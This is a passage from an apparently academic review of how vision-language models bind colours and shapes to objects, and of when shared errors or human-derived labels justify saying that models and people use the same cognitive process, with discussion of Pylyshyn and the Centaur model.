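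A model can name a neighbouring object's colour without mixing up features. If it picks out the second car instead of the third, it will report the second car's colour even if it binds colours to cars perfectly. An answer that combines features of two objects to describe one that isn't in the picture is better evidence of a binding error. Tests of binding should also check that the questions can't be answered without the picture. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) found that six models answered 66% to 95% of questions about parts and wholes correctly when shown only a grey image, where guessing would get 33% right.

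### Shared codes inside the models

If interference between shared codes causes the errors, those codes should be visible in the activations. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed models one coloured letter at a time, covering all 16 combinations of four colours and four letters. They averaged each combination's activations over 81 positions and measured how similar these averages were.

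The researchers compared the results with two ideal patterns. If the model uses shared codes for each colour and shape, its representation of a red L should be partly similar to those of a red T and a green L. If it uses a separate code for each combination, the representation of a red L should be similar only to itself. The last row of the table is calculated from these definitions, with combinations that share one feature counted as half similar.

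| Source of activations | Correlation with shared-code pattern | Correlation with separate-code pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| A perfectly shared code | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The two ideal patterns overlap because every combination is identical to itself in both. Qwen's correlation of 0.63 with the separate-code pattern is therefore close to what shared codes alone would produce, and isn't evidence that its codes are partly separate. Gemma fits the shared pattern less well, so the evidence for shared codes is weaker in that model.

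Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models use such codes. They averaged a model's activations for each colour in simple drawings to get a direction for that colour, then swapped one colour's direction for another's while the model processed a photograph. Three models named the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases, for example calling a red flower blue. Swapping directions found by ordinary probes worked only 3.7% of the time in two of the models, so a model may not use the direction that a probe uses to detect a colour.

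In visual search, the models were also less accurate the more the target's code overlapped with that of the most similar distractor. The correlations between overlap and accuracy were −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. As the theory predicts, the models missed targets that were present and reported ones that weren't there. But displays ranged from 2 to 40 objects, and a larger display is more likely to contain a close match to the target, so the number of objects may account for part of the correlation.

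Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that Qwen attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none. They interpret this as interference, but people also concentrate on objects that share a feature with the target, because it saves them from checking the rest. We cannot tell from the attention pattern alone whether it reflects interference or a sensible search.

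### An index for each object

A system with shared codes can avoid mix-ups if it also marks which features go together. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B marks this with an index based on an object's position, which stays the same whatever the object's colour or shape.

Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model should complete "This is an image with a red square and a" with "blue". The researchers ran the model on a second picture with the objects' positions swapped. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from the second run into the first, at the last word of the prompt.

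In the second picture, the object still to be described is the blue circle on the left. If a head carries the object's position, its copied output will indicate the left, where the first picture has the red square, so the model should become more likely to answer "red". If the head carries the colour, the copied output is still "blue" and the answer shouldn't change. In another test, the positions stayed the same but a different object replaced the blue circle, so only heads that carry features should change the answer.

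The first test identified heads mostly in layers 18 to 21, and the second mostly in layers 21 to 27. The model therefore seems to locate the object, then use that position to retrieve the object's features. The researchers named these heads for specific effects they had predicted, whereas the CogVision heads were chosen with probes.

Assouel and colleagues then changed the index itself. Each image token has a key, which attention heads use to select which tokens to read from. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures, then used that average to swap the positions in two objects' keys. When asked for one object's colour, the model now gave the other's, a binding error produced without changing the picture. The swap was 93% to 99% effective when they changed layers 21 to 28. Because the difference was averaged over many colours and shapes, it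 could not have worked by carrying a particular object's features.

### When the index fails

The index was weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this caused errors, Assouel and colleagues showed the model grids of objects with a caption that described all but one, and asked it to describe the object the caption left out. In some trials, they replaced the activation at the last word with an average from pictures with more varied objects.

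| Grid | Varied objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But the average came from pictures in which the missing object was in the same position, so it supplied that position to the model, which would help whatever the reason the model had failed to find the object. A useful control would be to make the same replacement in the 4 × 4 grids of varied objects, where accuracy could also have risen a lot. If it rose as much there, the result would be weak evidence about the role of shared features in particular.

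The paper does not establish why shared features weaken the index. One possible cause is that an earlier group of heads, which match each object in the caption to its place in the picture, match colour and shape separately. "Red square" would then partly match every red object and every square, making the resulting position less precise. Assouel and colleagues studied only one model, so other VLMs may bind features differently.

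### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one after another. Molmo-7B, which learned to count by writing each object's coordinates, may do something similar. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that while the model wrote a pair of coordinates, its attention to the image was concentrated on the corresponding object, with the closest match in layer 19. The model had been trained to write the coordinates, but its attention had not been trained directly.

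To test whether the attention determined the coordinates, the researchers swapped attention maps, which record how much attention each part of the image receives. While the model was writing one object's coordinates, they substituted the map from another object. This made the other object's coordinates more likely, and the effect was strongest in a few heads in layer 19, which they call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Stopping a few of these heads from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, but doing the same to random heads did not.

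The swaps also changed which object came next. The table applies the reported results to an invented picture with eight objects, numbered in the order the model normally goes through them.

| Change | Objects in the order the model points to them |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Object 5's map replaces object 2's | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Object 2's map replaces object 5's | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
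| The two maps change places | 1, 5, 6, 7, 2, then on from 7 |

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a record of the objects it has counted. Their results also fit a simpler rule, in which the model stores only the farthest point it has reached and continues from there. With a full record, it could have gone back to count objects 2, 3 and 4 in the second row, but it never did. A person who noticed they had skipped three cups would probably go back and count them.

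### What learning to point changes

The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B either to answer directly or to "point" first, by writing each object's coordinates, colour and shape. In the counting task, the training pictures had up to 10 objects and the test pictures had 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts. In the search task, the training pictures had at most one target. Both versions learned this task, but only the pointing version still worked when there were more targets, which should have made the task easier.

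These results show that pointing generalizes better, but binding doesn't explain all of the difference. The direct version was never trained on answers above 10. The pointing version numbered its coordinates, so it could get the total from the last number it wrote. Its training examples also contained much more information, since each gave the features and location of every object pointed to.

Other training formats help separate these explanations. The model did best when the coordinates came immediately before each description. It did less well when they came after the description, or when dots replaced the coordinates and the descriptions stayed. This comparison is the strongest evidence that selecting a location helps the model retrieve the right features, because the other formats also gave it extra text and a numbered list. It may also explain why describing each object was not enough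 for the models in Campbell and colleagues' study.

The search results do not establish the paper's claim that learning to point eliminates binding errors. In all the listed test sets for generalization, the pictures contained between 1 and 50 targets. An illusory conjunction would lead a model to report a target that wasn't there, so these pictures couldn't reveal one. In a separate measurement, the trained model attended more to the target and much less to distractors, which suggests less interference.

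Pointing also helps only if it is accurate. Before training, Qwen counted very poorly when asked to point, and even the trained version struggled to count objects in real photographs. Most of the newer models Jia and colleagues tested gained little or nothing from placing tags on objects. Xu and colleagues found that cropping a photograph around the right object, or asking the model to list the objects first, helped only some models.

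### How far the likeness to people goes

Models and people resemble each other more closely here than in most of the earlier comparisons. Both have more trouble keeping objects apart when the objects share features, and both do better when they handle them one at a time. Researchers have also changed the codes, the position index and the attention maps inside models, and the effects were those the theory predicts. But Declan Campbell co-wrote all four main studies that support this account, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

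Molmo visits objects in a fixed order, and Qwen2-VL-7B described objects in a 2 × 2 grid in reading order every time. People often count row by row too, which helps children avoid mistakes, but someone who understands counting should get the same total in any order. When Jia and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reverse its order, its answers disagreed 51.5 percentage points more often than when it repeated the same order. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was only 0.7 points, so not all VLMs share this weakness.

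Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to point in random order. It was no more accurate than the fixed-order version, but it was more robust to swapped attention maps. The fixed order may therefore come from the training examples rather than from a general need for one.

The pointing models write each position as text, which becomes part of the input for the next step, whereas a person can shift attention to a cup without putting its position into words. The models learned this procedure, including when to stop, from examples that researchers had designed. In the search examples, the model points to objects until it finds the target and then answers, or points to all of them if there is no target. The length of its responses would therefore increase more steeply with display size when the target is absent, as human search times do, but only because the researchers had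 built that rule into the training.

### What would count as solving the binding problem

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding in terms of information. Let F record which features are in a scene, such as red and square, and let O record which combinations are present, such as a red square. Let Z be a system's representation of the scene. The binding information in Z, beyond what the features already reveal, is

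I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F).

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the combinations when only the features are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the representation is also known.

Suppose a scene contains either a green square and a red circle or a red square and a green circle, with equal probability. Both scenes have the same colours and shapes, so a representation that only lists these features provides no information about which scene is present. One that also correctly records which colour belongs to which shape provides the one bit needed to tell them apart. If an observer swaps the colours in one in ten scenes, its reports provide only about 0.53 bits, so even occasional errors lose nearly half the information.

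Huang and colleagues used probes to estimate this quantity in DINOv2, an image encoder, with scenes of 18 coloured shapes. The encoder's single summary token held 42.4% of the binding information that can't be inferred from the features, and its full set of image tokens held 94.1%. Without subtracting what can be inferred from the features, the figures were 48.5% and 92.2%. These results agree with Michalkiewicz and colleagues' finding that the information is mostly present in the separate tokens but hard to recover from a summary.

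A high score for the tokens does not mean that the system has solved the binding problem. The original image would score 100%, because it fully determines which objects are present, but an image does no binding. The probe may do some of the binding itself when it selects the right token, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the information the probe extracts.

A stricter test would apply the same definition to a model's written descriptions instead of its activations. A model would count as having solved the binding problem for a set of scenes only if its descriptions gave all the information about which features belong to which object that the features alone leave open, even when many objects share features and the combinations are new to the model. The descriptions would also have to be correct, because a model that always swapped the two colours would still provide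 the full bit of information.

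## When shared errors or human labels are evidence of a shared process

A VLM may mix up the colours and shapes in a picture, as people sometimes do at a glance, without combining features the way people do. The picture might confuse any observer, whatever process it uses, or the model might have learned the mistake from human data. A shared error is evidence of a shared process only when explanations like these fail.

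### The argument from errors

The inference from errors to a process has four premises:

1. The model and people fail on the same items more often than their accuracies predict.
2. Neither the difficulty of the items for any solver nor training on human answers explains the overlap.
3. The process proposed for people predicts these errors, and rival processes do not.
4. The match survives new manipulations.

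If all four hold, the model and people probably share the process. This is not certain, because a rival explanation that nobody has thought of might predict the same errors.

Error consistency, measured by kappa, shows whether models and people make errors on the same images more often than expected by chance. On silhouettes, four VLMs were as consistent with people as people were with each other, although kappa also depends on accuracy and 80 pictures leave a wide margin of error.

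Shared errors can also come from images that are hard for any observer, and this explanation is harder to rule out. If fog hides a road sign, a driver and a model will both misread it, even if they read signs differently. On the silhouettes, even ResNet-50, a classifier with no language model, reached almost two thirds of the human ceiling for kappa. Either that network shares part of the human process or much of the agreement comes from outlines that are hard for any observer. A VLM's kappa is evidence of a specifically human process only if it clearly exceeds such a baseline.

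Training can also produce shared errors. People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues note that language models have the same bias. The models may have learned it from text by people who reason this way, or it might come from training to predict the next token, which favours probable text. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. People would probably do better on likely sentences too, but that would not show that their minds developed by predicting tokens.

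An error pattern favours one process only if other processes would not produce it. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, shows how much this matters:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | shared process) / P(match | rival process)

Suppose a shared process and a rival explanation are equally likely at first, and a shared process would produce a match between model and human 90% of the time. Seeing the match raises the probability of a shared process to only 60% if the match would occur 60% of the time under the rival, but to about 95% if it would occur 5% of the time. In visual search, GPT-5.5's effort on conjunction displays grew faster when the target was present than when it was absent, which the proposed human process did not predict.

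Each new manipulation is another chance to rule out other explanations. If three independent tests each favour a shared process by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1, but tests that reuse the same pictures and prompts are not independent. Models that gave human-like answers to famous illusions failed one such test by also reporting illusions in pictures that had none.

### Same answers or same procedure

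In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a mind. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn called the set of basic operations the functional architecture.

*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and sending back a response. Some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person, although its author had not designed ELIZA to understand anything.

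If two procedures give the same answers, researchers have to look at their side effects to tell whether they share a process. Pylyshyn proposed three kinds of evidence: the time each procedure takes, the errors it makes and its intermediate states.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg used response times to study how people search their memory. People memorized a short list and then judged whether a test item was on it. If they checked the list item by item and stopped at a match, each extra item on the list should have added half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". If they always checked the whole list, each extra item should have added the same time to both. Sternberg's results fitted the second pattern. He could not have distinguished the two procedures by accuracy, because both give the right answer.

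Response times can be misleading even in studies of people alone. In another experiment that Dawson describes, people memorized a map, focused on one place in their mental image of it, and pressed a button when they "arrived" at another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, which suggested that the mental image had spatial extent. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment but asked for the compass direction of the second place, and distance no longer affected response times. People in the original experiment had probably taken longer because they understood the task as a journey. A model that reproduced their response times might therefore share only their interpretation of the instructions.

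Errors are most informative when they follow a detailed rule. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's book, describes research that found many specific rules behind children's seemingly random mistakes in subtraction. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 26 for 52 − 38, instead of 14. The same rule predicts 35 for 71 − 46 and a correct answer for 68 − 25, which needs no borrowing. If a model made these errors on new problems, without having learned from children's answers, it would probably be using the same rule.

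According to Dawson, people mistake a briefly shown E for an F more often than an F for an E. This makes sense if they accumulate the strokes of a letter and sometimes miss one, since an E without its bottom stroke is an F. A system that compared whole shapes might make both mistakes equally often.

Researchers can look for intermediate states by asking people to think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They mapped one person's attempt as a graph of 238 states and wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80% of it. Pylyshyn warned that people may leave out steps or invent them afterwards, and the same is true of a model's reasoning tokens. Researchers can also change a model's intermediate states. For instance, swapping a model's attention maps changed which object it pointed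 to next.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot distinguish between rival computational models of the mind unless the states those models propose correspond to kinds of brain states. In a comparison with a VLM, this objection applies only to the human side, because researchers can record every activation in an open model but have to infer most of the human procedure from behaviour.

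Pylyshyn's full standard may also be too strict. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out that a transformer and a brain do not share the same basic operations and do not need to. They propose comparing people and machines on seven features of a process instead, such as revising failed attempts, tolerating uncertainty and answering objections. These features suit a scientist's work on a problem better than a question about cups, because a person who sees three cups at a glance does not revise failed attempts or answer objections. For questions about images, it is more useful to ask whether the main steps correspond and whether manipulations affect them in the same way, whatever operations carry them out.

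### A lookup table of one person's answers

Suppose Anna answers questions about 1,000 pictures, and a programmer stores her answers in a table. When shown one of the pictures, the program looks up her answer. Its kappa with Anna is 1, and it gives the same wrong answers she did. If Anna repeated the test a month later, she would probably get different pictures wrong, so the program would match her first answers better than she would. It does this without counting or comparing anything in the pictures.

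If the programmer also stored Anna's response times and the thoughts she spoke aloud, the program could reproduce those too. So even with more detailed human data, the comparison is persuasive only if the test includes cases the program could not have stored.

The table has no entry for picture 417 turned upside down. The programmer could not store every possible picture in advance, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares can form 2^100 pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If a system still makes Anna's errors after many changes the programmer did not foresee, it must be computing its answers, but perhaps not as she does. A slightly better program could find the stored picture most similar to the new one and copy Anna's answer, and so reproduce many of her errors on new pictures without counting the cups.

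Two systems can also behave alike because they deal with the same world. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes an imaginary box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse (i) normally comes before a single pulse (e), but the order reverses after one particular pattern (c), because the words follow the spelling rule "i before e except after c". A simple model could predict this order perfectly and reveal almost nothing about the box. If the box sent German words, the regularity would disappear without any change to the box.

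The five-legged dogs may be a similar case. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so any system that uses experience to fill in what it sees poorly will tend to answer "four", whatever procedure it uses.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The closest real counterpart to Anna's table is Centaur, a text-only language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

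They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The table shows these averages converted back into probabilities (the geometric means of p). The specialized models are existing psychological models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
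| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, and did so in tasks that differed from its training data, so it is more than a table of stored answers. Binz and colleagues also ran it on its own, so that each choice depended on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. On one gambling task, it earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. In economic games, it predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial agent.

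Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns what it uses to make its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as repetition. Suppose a person playing two slot machines chooses the left one 55 times and then the right one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it doesn't explain why the person switched. Centaur beat specialized models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, when the researchers removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models.

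In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions, removed all the context, or replaced the instructions with misleading ones. Richardson and colleagues report that Centaur often still fit the choices people had made under the original instructions, and they take this as a sign that it does not use what the instructions mean. People would have changed their behaviour, so Centaur no longer matches them under these changes.

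Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur behaves like people when it makes its own choices. In one task with two slot machines, one machine paid out more often for 50 rounds, then the other did. People switch after several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but came closer to switching as it should. The researchers took the reference behaviour for this task from a simple learning model rather than from people, so the comparison with people is less direct.

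Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the gambling task for which Binz and colleagues had reported human-like results. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had compared total rewards and a measure of how much the players sought information, so the two studies tested different aspects of the behaviour. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of the current one.

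Other critics object to inferring cognition from behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) question whether reproducing human behaviour indicates that the model's mechanisms align with human ones.

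Some of this criticism applies more to an earlier claim than to the published one. Pirolli notes that Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a true unified model of human cognition and later tempered this. The published paper calls it a step towards a theory and shows one way to use it. In one experiment, people chose between products based on expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple written rule missed, then revised the rule until it fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. The revised rule may describe how people made these choices, and Centaur did not have to follow the same procedure to help the researchers find it.

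Namazova and colleagues grant that a model can be a useful simulator without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. There is also some evidence that Centaur resembles people in more than its individual choices. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on Centaur, compared measures of process as well as output. According to Richardson and colleagues, they found that Centaur behaved more like people than leading AI agents did, but could still be told apart from them. Training a model on the process measures brought it closer to people on the trained tasks but helped little on new ones.

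Centaur shows why we have to rule out training on human answers before treating shared errors as evidence of a shared process. In familiar experiments, that training is enough to explain Centaur's match with people. It explains less on logical reasoning, but fine-tuning raised the typical probability of people's answers by only about four percentage points in that case. Most VLMs have not learned from trial-by-trial human choices, but they have learned from captions and explanations that people wrote, so training could often explain their match with people too.

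### When different errors do not mean different reasoning

Inferring different processes from different errors is just as risky. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that people and machines may perform differently because of superficial constraints on what they can show, even when they share the underlying ability. Such constraints include image resolution, response format and time limits.

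A person and a VLM can both count cups one at a time and still fail on different photographs if the model receives smaller versions of them. The model will miss the tiny cups at the back, while the person will sometimes lose count among the large ones at the front. Response format can also make their errors differ, as when people draw their answer to a grid puzzle and models have to write out every cell.

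Researchers can test whether a constraint such as low image resolution explains why people and a model make different errors by showing both the same small photograph. If their errors become more alike, resolution explained at least part of the difference. If they do not, that explanation is weaker. Someone could then blame the prompt, and after that the viewing time, so the argument is stronger when researchers name the constraint in advance.

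Testing models and people under equal conditions can bias the comparison, because some human limits are part of the process under study. If people search conjunction displays one item at a time because of a limit on binding features, a model without that limit would not need to do so. Forcing it to look at one item at a time might produce human-like errors, but it would also impose the process the experiment was meant to detect.

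Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that demanding human-like processes can be a bias. Evaluators may overlook obstacles that keep a model from showing an ability, or dismiss a successful strategy only because people do not use it.

The second warning is right about ability, but it does not settle whether a model is human-like. Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?* that computers do arithmetic completely differently from how people learn it at school. They add correctly, but they are a poor model of a child who forgets to carry. A researcher can therefore accept that a VLM can count while denying that it counts the way people do.

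A strategy can also deserve criticism for reasons other than being unlike a human one. Claude's rule about the second-lowest colour code, for example, would give the wrong answer on other grids. Beger and colleagues add that human-like concepts are useful because people have to work with these systems. A user who asks for the top object needs the model to identify it even when an unrelated pattern points to another object.

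### The argument for a human label

The case for calling part of a model an "inference head" or a "memory head" runs parallel to the argument from errors. It also has four premises:

1. The label predicts what the part does on new tasks.
2. The part is causally specific, so disabling it harms the named function much more than other functions, and more than equal damage elsewhere does.
3. Rival labels predict the results less well.
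4. Damage to the part produces the errors people make when the human process fails.

To test the first, researchers have to say in advance which new tasks should engage the part and which should not. Listing tasks that did engage it is not enough, for the same reason that reverse inference from brain activity is weak. The predictions should cover tasks that look alike when only some need the function, and tasks that look different but all need it.

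To show causal specificity, researchers need to compare the effect with that of equal damage in the same layers, and also test other functions that are about equally difficult. Otherwise, performance on mathematics might fall more than performance on naming colours only because mathematics was harder to begin with.

Researchers should test a head's proposed label against the simplest alternatives. They could check whether a "mathematics head" responds only to numerals by using sums written in words and passages full of dates that require no calculation. If the head responds to the dates and not to the sums, "numeral head" is the better name.

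The fourth premise makes the label a human one, and it requires human data. Dawson describes how people recalling letters they have just read tend to confuse those that sound alike, which suggests that they hold the letters in memory as sounds. If researchers named a group of heads "verbal short-term memory" after this human system, damaging those heads should produce the same confusions, such as B for V. Random omissions would show that the heads help with the task but would not support the human name. Similarly, in psychology, brain surgery that disrupted one kind of memory and spared another helped to establish that the two are separate.

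Researchers can use a more modest label without the fourth premise. The evidence from swapped attention maps supports the claim that certain heads select a location in the picture, and this claim would hold even if people selected locations differently. To say that the heads perform human visual attention, researchers would also have to show that the heads have the same limits as human attention and fail in the same ways.

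### What different kinds of evidence can show

Each kind of evidence removes some explanations and leaves others open. The entries assume that the experiment has enough items and suitable controls.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | A large difference in overall success on the test | Almost any difference in procedure |
| Error consistency above chance | Unrelated errors | Items that are hard for every solver, or training on human answers |
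| The same wrong answers | Agreement only about which items are hard | Misleading items, or errors learned from human text |
| Time or tokens that rise under the same conditions | Procedures whose effort would not rise in this way | Serial or parallel processing, or tokens that do not measure effort |
| Written steps that fit the answer | Stated rules that contradict the answer | Steps composed afterwards, or several rules with the same result |
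| A match that survives new manipulations | Stored answers, and shortcuts that the manipulation breaks | Other procedures that respond in the same way |
| Different errors under equal conditions | The particular constraint that the researchers removed as the whole explanation | Other constraints, or a shared ability used in different ways |
| A probe that reads a property from activations | The absence of that information | Whether the model uses it |
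| Swapped activations that change the answer as predicted | The idea that those activations have no effect on the answer | Whether the human process works in the same way |
| Damage that harms one function, while damage elsewhere harms another | General damage as the whole explanation | Narrower labels that fit equally well |
| Damage that produces the human pattern of failure, when other damage does not | A human name with no link to human failures | Different basic operations, or another process with the same weak points |
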